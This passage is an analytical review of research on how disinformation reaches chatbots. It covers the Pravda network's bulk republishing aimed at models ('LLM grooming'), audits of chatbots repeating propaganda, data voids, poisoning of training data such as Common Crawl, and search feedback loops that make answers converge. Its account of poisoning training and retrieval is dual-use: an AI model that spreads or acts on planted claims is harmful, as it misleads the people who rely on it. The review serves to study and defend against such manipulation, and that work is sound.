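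Metales and colleagues instead removed copies before the model saw them. They inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, used software to group articles that seemed to share a source, and showed the model one report per group. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were copies and 14% when they were machine rewrites, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. Comparing the wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but no machine rewrites, so the researchers added a check for whether a report named any new people, places or organisations. That check recognised only 17% of the articles that human journalists had based on a shared source.

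A simpler approach is to tell the model to count each source once. In Shao and colleagues' puzzles, this nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were fully dependent. But when independent reports shared a source label, Opus and Sol discarded good evidence and gave worse answers than they did without the instruction. Neither approach helps if several outlets agree on a false claim and each writes its own story, because their reports are not copies and don't name a common source.

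## Do propaganda sites get their claims into chatbot answers?

Copies of a false story can make a model more confident in it, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, produces copies on a huge scale. It publishes almost nothing original. It automatically translates posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels and republishes them on sites aimed at particular countries. In February 2026, for example, a Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment reported that Ukraine's president had described the front line as "catastrophic" in a call with Belgium's prime minister. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported the call, but 20 Pravda sites ran the story. A chatbot that searched for the call could find 20 pages that all go back to one doubtful report.

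### A network that may write for machines

VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, exposed the network in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on Tigerweb in 2025. Estimates of the network's size vary. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, dates the network to 2014 and counts 87 sites and 5.8 million articles. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, counts more than 150 sites in over 80 languages, and Re: Russia counts 182 domains and subdomains.

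The network's output is usually given as 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. That is hard to reconcile with ISD's total, because at that rate the network would have published 5.8 million articles in about 19 months. Re: Russia also reports 20,273 articles in 48 hours, which works out to 3.7 million a year, so the annual figure may have been extrapolated from a short sample.

The sites are awkward to use, and few people seem to visit them. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes an assessment by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, which concluded that the most likely audience is automated. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic of publishing claims in bulk so that language models take them in through training, search or both.

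There is less evidence of intent than the name suggests. Much of it is a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan is known for a different set of sites, which pose as American local newspapers. According to UTS (2025), he has also said that his sites "infected approximately 35 per cent" of the world's AI. That figure looks suspiciously similar to the results of chatbot audits.

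The network also gets material from sanctioned Russian outlets past EU bans, and it reaches human writers. ISD found 919 sites that had linked to Pravda articles within a year. Of the 303 in English, 81% treated the article as credible, including pages at *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. Search engines treat links as a sign of trust, so even a page that refutes a Pravda article can help that article rank higher.

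### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network. It also sells AI companies data for debunking false claims, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need help. Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

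The audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims. NewsGuard's standard method, which *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) applied to Dougan's sites, uses three prompts for each claim. A neutral prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes that it is, and a "malign actor" prompt comes from someone who wants to spread it. With three prompts per claim, the ten chatbots would have given 450 answers in total. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive, which is consistent with 151, 217 and 82 answers. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*.

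In a second test of Pravda claims in May, chatbots spread the claims or failed to respond 24% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The comparable total for March was about 52%, if inconclusive answers count as failures to respond.

Most other rounds have used false claims from the news in general, and their results vary widely. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 28.5% of answers in June 2025. The rate fell to 20% a month later in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), then rose to 35% in August. It was just over 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten claims. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much within a summer. With so few claims in a round, two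 or three that are unusually hard to check can change the result by several percentage points.

The August 2025 figure of 35% became news because it was nearly double the 18% of a year earlier, as NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported. But chatbots had also gone from giving no response to 31% of prompts in August 2024 to answering all of them in August 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. Debunks must therefore have risen too, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose less sharply, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between the two tests developers had given chatbots web access and made them more likely to answer.

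A newer test from July 2026 had more encouraging results. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which was about a historic site that Russia had shelled. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

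### A rate of 5%

Seven weeks after NewsGuard's first Pravda report, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, and got a far lower figure than NewsGuard's. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three covered well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They ran each prompt four times on each chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

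Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), but just four of those used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which is misleading when the story is invented.

Copilot cited Pravda much more often than the low average suggests. It produced almost all of the 34 Pravda links, and all 34 appeared in answers to the ten narrow prompts. Copilot gave 80 answers to those prompts and cited Pravda in roughly 40% of them.

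### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, each run 32 times | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | The same | Linking to a Pravda site, even to debunk it | 8% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims, two questions each | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

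The results depend heavily on which questions are asked. NewsGuard tests only false claims, many of them obscure, so its 33% doesn't measure how often an ordinary user meets propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues included three falsehoods that any chatbot with a search tool should be able to reject. But easier questions can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. The five NewsGuard prompts in Alyukov and colleagues' study produced 160 answers, and even if all 21 false answers had come from those prompts, the rate would have been only 13%.

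Some of the rest probably comes from which chatbots each group tested. NewsGuard's ten included smaller services such as Mistral's, while Alyukov and colleagues chose four of the most widely used. Timing may also have helped, because by April NewsGuard had published a report debunking its test claims on the web, where a search tool could find it.

The style of the prompts can affect the measured rate of false claims as much as the choice of chatbot does. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 10% of its answers to neutral prompts, 30% to leading ones and 60% to malign ones. NewsGuard's average across the three types would be 33%, while a test without malign prompts, like NPR's, would give 20%. Malign prompts are a fair test of whether a propagandist can use a chatbot to write propaganda, but they don't show whether it misleads someone who wants to know the truth. Leading questions are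 more realistic, because people who have heard a rumour often ask about it as if it were true. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that chatbots became less reliable on current news when the prompt was imperfect.

Scoring rules differ as well. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the claim, accurately analysed the premise or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding rules, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunks separately, so the second criticism is hard to judge without the coding rules.

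ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (2025) reports that 18% of answers from four chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state, a much broader category than Pravda. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat false claims, since an answer can cite such a source to quote a Russian official accurately or to expose a lie.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to data voids, queries for which few trustworthy pages exist. If a user asks about a detail that only Pravda has covered, a search tool has nothing better to return.

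For example, after a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that it had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's defence command told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor. According to *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), the name had previously been associated only with an obscure Danish immigrant to America in the 19th century. A search for the pilot would therefore have found little except the false claim, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated it.

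The two explanations are more compatible than the argument between their supporters suggests. Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, also blames data voids, but thinks propagandists fill them on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda republishes everything its sources produce, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a network targeting voids would concentrate on obscure topics. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but it matters less for the outcome, because a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them.

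They also argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts, not just narrow ones. This seems wrong, because planted text should have the most effect where little true text competes with it, in training as well as in search. The pattern they found therefore fits both explanations. A model could also repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anyone.

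In their audit, 17 of the 21 false answers did not cite a Pravda link as support. Fourteen of the 21 came from Gemini, which hardly ever cited the network. Data voids explain Copilot's links well, but they don't obviously explain Gemini's mistakes. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is an unlikely cause because several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same prompts. But the prompts were built around the false claims, so chatbots that simply agreed with the user would also have given the same answers.

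Removing the Pravda network from search results would not solve the problem. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories, citing other Russian propaganda sources instead. This also makes it hard to say how much Pravda contributed, since a chatbot might have found the Jepp Hansen story on another site and given the same answer without Pravda's copy.

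Data voids are larger in languages with fewer reliable pages. Sadeghi cites tests by *The Times* of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The audits by NPR and by Alyukov and colleagues were in English, so they may understate the risk in other languages.

### The report that *Le Point* never published

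In NPR's July 2026 test, Meta AI repeated an invented claim. The testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report by the French magazine *Le Point*, then described what had been "reported".

*Le Point* had published no such report. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine and that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread. Meta AI's answer did include the caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. NPR's reporters reviewed the answer themselves and compared it with NewsGuard's fact check. The case concerns one chatbot, and others may have answered the question better.

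The chatbot treated the story as a real report that needed a second source, but the report was fake. Checking the magazine's reliability would have made this mistake worse, because *Le Point* is reputable. The chatbot should have checked whether the article appeared on the magazine's own site.

Publishing a correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the false claims. But Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

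### Search or memory?

All the chatbots NPR tested had web access, and Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions, so neither audit shows what the models had learned in training. Some Pravda material has certainly reached sites where developers collect text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost 80% of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian versions, and only 133 were in English. A link to the network doesn't mean that the page repeats a false claim, and many of the links supported biographies or chronologies of the war. The Ukrainian pages included detailed accounts of Russian losses, which the Kremlin would not want a model to learn.

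The same investigation tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. None of them warned users about the network or refused to guide them to it, even when the sources they listed included reports exposing it. The test was quick and gave no error rate.

Pravda pages are also now in Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted about 40,000 in English by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This is a tiny share, since a single monthly crawl has about two billion pages. DFRLab cites the 250-document backdoor as a warning, but Pravda's claims, unlike a backdoor, have to compete with plenty of accurate reporting about Ukraine.

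DFRLab then looked for traces of propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B, an open Meta model. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being archived isn't enough for a text to be memorised. The test can't yet show whether a model has memorised Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023.

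A model can also memorise an article without believing it. A better test would be to turn search off and ask the model about two sets of false claims, some that Pravda published before the model's training data ended and some that the researchers had just made up. The invented claims would show how often the model agrees with whatever the question suggests. If it endorsed 12% of the Pravda claims and 9% of the invented ones, training could explain the difference of about three percentage points.

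To measure the effect of retrieval, researchers could keep the model and the question fixed and change only the search results. They could remove just the Pravda pages to measure the network's own effect, then remove every page with the same story to measure the story's total effect. To measure the effect of training, they would ideally compare two copies of a model, one trained with Pravda pages and one without. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers left the network's sites out of its training data, but there is no otherwise identical version trained with them.

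Researchers have come closest to such an experiment with Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) found that 1.64% of documents in the Chinese part of an open training corpus shared long passages with state-scripted or state-curated articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24% for some search terms. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of the matches.

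They then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers about China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The model did not use search, so the change must have come from training.

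Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the tests on current models and reports that this still holds for every model tested, and that newer models have memorised far more of the state media's phrases. These experiments measured how favourable the answers were, not whether models repeated particular false claims. The articles were written for Chinese readers, so propaganda can influence a model even if nobody planned it.

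## What happens when search results are written by AI?

False claims can also get into a chatbot's search results without a deliberate effort like the Pravda network. Suppose a clinic asks a chatbot about sore eyes and publishes the answer as an advice page. A search engine indexes the page, another chatbot retrieves it for the next person who asks, and somebody publishes that answer too. Model collapse involves a similar loop, but each cycle requires a training run. The search loop doesn't change the model's weights, so a cycle can take just days.

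*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test of this speed. Researchers published three posts about each of ten invented topics on large public platforms, then asked ten AI search services three questions per topic every day for a week. For one topic, roughly 35% of the 210 answers cited the posts or repeated their made-up details. For another, none did, apparently because the services misread the topic's name. DeepSeek did not cite the posts for any of the ten topics.

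The loop's effect depends on the question. When many answers are acceptable, it can make a model's answers more alike without making them false. But if only one answer is right and the model gets it wrong, the loop can make the pages that would have corrected the error harder to find.

### From the pool to the top ten

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a two-stage decline in search results. First, well-written machine-generated pages crowd out human ones while answers stay accurate. Then low-quality or deliberately misleading pages enter the results. The researchers, who work for the search company NAVER, tested the stages separately, so their experiment doesn't show that the first leads to the second.

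The researchers took 1,000 search questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. They then added up to 20 machine-written pages per question, one at a time, raising the machine-written share from zero to 67%. In the first stage, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, merged several of the Google pages into one article and included their distinctive keywords, as a content farm might. In the second stage, it wrote a clickbait article without seeing the Google pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones.

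Two rankers picked the top ten pages. One was BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often the question's words appear in it and gives rare words more weight. Keyword methods like this are still common in large collections because they are efficient, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). The other was GPT-5-nano, which ordered the pages by meaning and also wrote the final answers.

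| Ranker | Machine-written share of pool | Content-farm pages: share of top ten | Content-farm pages: answer accuracy | Misleading pages: share of top ten | Misleading pages: answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 24.3% | 66.8% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 19.0% | 65.6% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 68.4% | 0% | 68.4% |
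| Language model | 50% | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.01% | 69.0% |
| Language model | 67% | 80.0% | 70.2% | 0.09% | 67.9% |

When content-farm pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten, about 13 percentage points more than if the rankers had picked pages at random. The gap was larger when these pages made up half the pool, where the language model gave them 76% of the top ten places.

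The pages partly deserved those places, since a larger model that judged every page marked 67% of the content-farm articles as correct, compared with 52% of the Google pages. This helps explain why answers stayed accurate. But the sources became less varied. By the end, 82% to 87% of citations went to machine-written articles, all based on the same ten Google results per question. The experiment covers only one round of the feedback loop, because GPT-5-nano always wrote from the original pages and never from its own earlier answers.

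BM25 let in far more misleading pages than the language model did. Its rate fell from 24% to 19% as the pool gained misleading pages, which is odd, since a new misleading page should only push out an old one by taking its place. The rate probably fell because BM25 weights words by their rarity, and every added page changes which words are rare.

The language model probably got its near-zero rate by ranking pages by relevance or style. It can't have been ranking them by accuracy, because it put almost every Google page above almost every misleading one, even though the judge marked 38% of the misleading pages as correct and failed 48% of the Google pages. A copy of a good page with one number changed might therefore get past it easily.

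Misleading pages had little effect on the answers. Even with BM25, they received at most 0.5% of citations. Accuracy with BM25 fell by 2.6 points, but much of that fall could be chance, because accuracy with the other ranker varied by 2.4 points even though almost no misleading pages reached its top ten.

### Do rankers prefer machine-written text?

The content-farm articles had better answers and extra keywords, so their success doesn't show that rankers favour machine writing as such. A fairer test compares a human passage with a machine rewrite that has the same meaning. Dai and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and reported that neural rankers, which compare numerical representations of a question and a passage, tend to rank the rewrite higher.

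Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced that result with four rankers, but noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. One of the rankers, Contriever, also exists in a version without this training. On a set of scientific claims, that version put a relevant human-written passage first 27.7% of the time and a relevant machine rewrite first 22.7% of the time. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

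*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger comparison of 13 rankers on 14 collections. The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in every collection, while the other eight gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues think rankers trained on these labels learn to use fluency as a sign of relevance, because passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection. Machine-written text also tends to be more fluent, so these rankers favour it.

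However, fluency, measured as low perplexity, had only a tiny correlation with the rankers' scores (−0.02 to −0.03). When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the rankers' own internal representations, it matched relevance about as often as chance. The evidence that training causes the bias is therefore stronger than the evidence about which feature of the text is responsible.

If training is the cause, developers can change it. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing irrelevant training passages that were as fluent as the relevant ones, and by removing the associated component from a trained ranker's representations. The bias doesn't reduce accuracy when a machine rewrite keeps the original's meaning, but it becomes a problem when the rewrite introduces an error.

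### Answers that become the same

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran the loop for many rounds. Both work for Graphite, the search marketing agency that estimated that half of new articles are machine-written, and marketers care a lot about which brands AI answers mention. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. It then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles, which were added to the set for the next round.

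This simulation had three versions. In one, new articles replaced all the pages every round. In another, an article replaced one original page each round. In the most realistic version, the articles were added to a pool that kept all the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant excerpts.

Most questions called for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. For these, a run counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same things. The rest called for advice, such as how to improve a personal brand, and a run counted as collapsed if every sampled pair of answers had essentially the same meaning.

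| Simulation | Model | Comparisons collapsed: first → last round | Advice collapsed: first → last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all pages | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace one page per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search a growing pool | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search a growing pool, more questions | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

Of 1,528 runs across 1,019 questions, 79.6% ended in collapse. Some of these runs used Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Answers did not converge in a control without the model's own articles.

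These results measure the variety of answers, not their truth. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because those have one correct answer, so users should want identical replies. Variety disappeared on the questions they did ask. Asked for the best Twitch streamers, GPT-5.2 at first named some in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. "Ninja", a frequent choice at the start, had gone, while "xQc" had risen from half the answers to all of them. Nine runs of this question ended with different sets of names, so which streamers remained depended partly on luck.

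Replacing a single page with one of the model's own articles was enough to collapse 23% of the comparison questions, compared with 29% when its articles replaced every page. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time they were available, versus 9.4% for other machine-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones.

GPT-5.2 also scored its own articles higher than the original pages for directness and relevance, though not for accuracy. Among pages with top marks for directness, relevance and organisation, it still cited its own 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%. In a regression that controlled for eight measures of quality, a page's citation rate was 26 percentage points higher if GPT-5.2 had written it, while being machine-written added nothing by itself.

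That is good evidence of a preference, but it is unclear whether the model prefers its own writing or any ready-made answer. Each article was an expanded answer to the same question, based on the same sources, so it would naturally agree with the model's next answer. Testing an article that a different model had written in the same way would help separate the two explanations, but Druck and Smith leave that for later. They also added no new human pages during the runs, which probably made collapse more likely.

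Models can also converge without preferring their own writing. In Wang, Pang and colleagues' *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral shared a collection that started with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency, split almost evenly between positive, neutral and negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the collection, wrote a sentence about Bitcoin's prospects and added it to the collection. The measured distance between the models' answers fell from about 20 to about 5, and each model's own answers became less varied. The experiment used one opinion question, so it also shows a loss of diversity rather than error.

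All 20 human posts were still in the collection at the end, but they made up only about a tenth of it. Keeping old text gives weaker protection here than it does in training, where it largely prevented a rise in average error. This is clearest when a search tool selects pages, because a human page ranked eleventh has no effect on a model that reads only the top ten excerpts.

### When the loop keeps an error alive

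The best evidence on factual questions comes from an older study, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of the time, including GPT-3.5, on 200 questions from each of four standard sets. The researchers added the models' answers to the searchable collection and had the models answer again from the new search results, for ten rounds in all.

By the end, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This is less alarming given that the models had by then added about 50 documents per question, enough to fill all 50 places. The share of questions answered correctly stayed roughly level, but the share with a correct answer in the top five results fell by an average of 21.4% on one question set and 19.4% on another.

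Both could happen because nearly all the top pages now agreed with the model when it answered correctly, while almost none contained the right answer when it was wrong, although many had at the start. Fewer than 1% of questions changed from right to wrong, or back, in the later rounds. So the loop made few new errors but removed the evidence that could have corrected the old ones, and a developer who tracked only average accuracy would have missed this loss.

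An error tends to spread if each false page leads, on average, to more than one new false page. Suppose models read a false page while writing 1,000 answers before it drops out of the search results, and people publish one in 200 of those answers without checking it. If other pages contradict the error and 10% of the answers repeat it, the page leads to half a new false page on average, and the error tends to die out. If no other page covers the subject and 60% of the answers repeat the error, the page leads to three new false pages on average, and those lead to nine more.

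Convergence could also turn scattered errors into a consistent one. A model that doesn't know an obscure person's birthday may give a different date each time. If someone publishes one of those dates and the model keeps citing it, its answers could settle on that wrong date, just as the list of streamers settled on one set of names. The questions Druck and Smith chose didn't test this.

Models may also pass on a false claim without endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models wrote short articles about 12 facts over five rounds, using material in which false accounts outnumbered true ones three to one. In one condition, the articles from each round became part of the material for the next. In the other, outside accounts were used in place of those articles.

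In the final round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles appeared in the search results, compared with 85 when they didn't. But only 14 endorsed it, down from 22. For example, the models stopped writing that a NASA briefing had taken place in Houston (it was in Washington) and instead wrote that "most community posts" placed it there. A later reader could easily take that as evidence that the briefing was in Houston.

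Six of the seven extra articles came from one model, Kimi, so the increase may not hold for models in general. Removing the false details from the returned articles also made little difference, because the other material still contained them. Cleaning up the feedback loop does little by itself when false accounts keep arriving from outside it.

### What search services cite now

The two main measurements of machine-written sources differ. *Synthetic Sources?* classified as machine-written about 16% of the pages that AI search services cited. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Druck and Smith put ChatGPT's figure at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They asked mostly for comparisons of products, brands and places, which attract marketing pages, and they also counted pages that their detector labelled as a mix of human and machine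 writing. Their June figure for advice questions alone was 27.5%.

Neither measurement shows how many of those pages began as answers from the same model that later cited them. That feedback loop drove collapse in the simulations. A detector can't identify such pages, and it would miss an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list of recommendations. Nobody has yet shown that this loop is making answers converge on the live web.

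The clearest real case of models reading a machine-written reference work is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 and writes with its own AI. The search marketing company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts (about 2%) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (about 21%), according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Claude has drawn on Grokipedia too, and gives examples of the encyclopedia's errors, such as a claim that pornography contributed to the AIDS crisis.

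Two per cent is a small share, but Grokipedia tends to appear in answers to obscure questions. In the Guardian's tests, reprinted in Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, GPT-5.2 cited it nine times across more than a dozen questions. The subjects included the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of a British historian, and subjects like these are often data voids.

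## Do models trust reliable sources more, and can they be made to?

A careful reader would give Grokipedia's article on a British historian less weight than a published biography. A chatbot could do the same, because search tools usually give it each page's address along with the text. Models can often identify the more reliable of two sources when asked, but this ability has surprisingly little effect on their answers.

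### Reliable and unreliable news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial, a model answered a numerical question, such as what Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils was in 1984. The researchers then told it that a news site had given some answer, and asked what it thought now. The site's supposed answer was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Each of the 132 sites had a reliability score that combined existing ratings.

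The researchers measured two abilities:

- Source discernment is the correlation between how far a model changes its answer and how reliable the source is.
- Truth discernment is the correlation between how far a model changes its answer and how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer. If the truth is 100 and the model first said 180, a claim of 50 is 30 closer, and a claim of 300 is 120 further away.

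Both are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and a model that ignored reliability or truth altogether would score zero.

Source discernment was close to zero in every model (0.02 to 0.06). When two sites made the same claim, the more reliable site changed models' answers more only 51% to 52% of the time, barely above chance. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 in GPT-5. Larger and newer models did better on truth discernment but not on source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, whereas judging a news site requires knowledge of that site. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so their results may not describe current models.

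A site's popularity, measured by links from other sites, had about twice as much influence as its reliability (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). Both effects are tiny, but they favour an attacker who can get a false claim onto a popular site.

Some of the low scores are reasonable, because a model that is sure of the right answer should ignore a wrong claim from any site. Models kept their first answer in 48% of trials. But when they started with a wrong answer and changed it, the new answer was further from the truth slightly more often than it was closer (22.1% of all trials against 21.3%). Models also made worse use of claims on subjects where their first answers were less accurate, which is where they most needed outside evidence.

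### Kinds of source, and repetition

Models distinguish between broad kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that described the same invented person, place or thing but disagreed on one detail. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the attributions shifted the model's answer. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, which is consistent with the effect of popularity on the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested.

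Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice under the same username, every model favoured it over the government's. The models still favoured the government when the researchers named two users above a single copy of the table, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of sources. But in Metales and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

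Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, made the differences between sources more obvious. They generated documents about invented subjects in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each document with its supposed source. In one example, the encyclopedia gives a government institute's budget as $11 billion and a character in a story puts it at $9.5 billion. The instructions warned models to ignore untrustworthy documents.

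Models that reason before answering usually chose the better source when two documents disagreed. Models did much worse when the only relevant document was untrustworthy, as in a data void, and they should have said they didn't know. In those cases, every model repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time.

In a third task, models wrote a factual summary based on several documents, and reasoning models were again better at leaving out the unreliable material. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better than smaller ones. Models did worse on real news articles than on the generated documents, possibly because the reliable and unreliable articles had similar styles.

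### Models that don't act on their own ratings

All the models in the SMeL Test could say which sources were better when asked directly. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models act on such judgments. They told models to rate a site's reliability from 0 to 1, then reconsider their answer, changing it more if the site was more reliable. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the composite ratings, so they had some idea of which sites were reliable, but source discernment rose only to 0.089. Measured against the models' own ratings, discernment was 0.46, well short of 1, so their answers followed even those ratings only loosely.

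Asking a model to decide first whether its original answer was correct helped it keep correct answers. Asking it to reason step by step improved truth discernment. Asking it to apply Bayes' rule improved source discernment but made it more likely to abandon correct answers.

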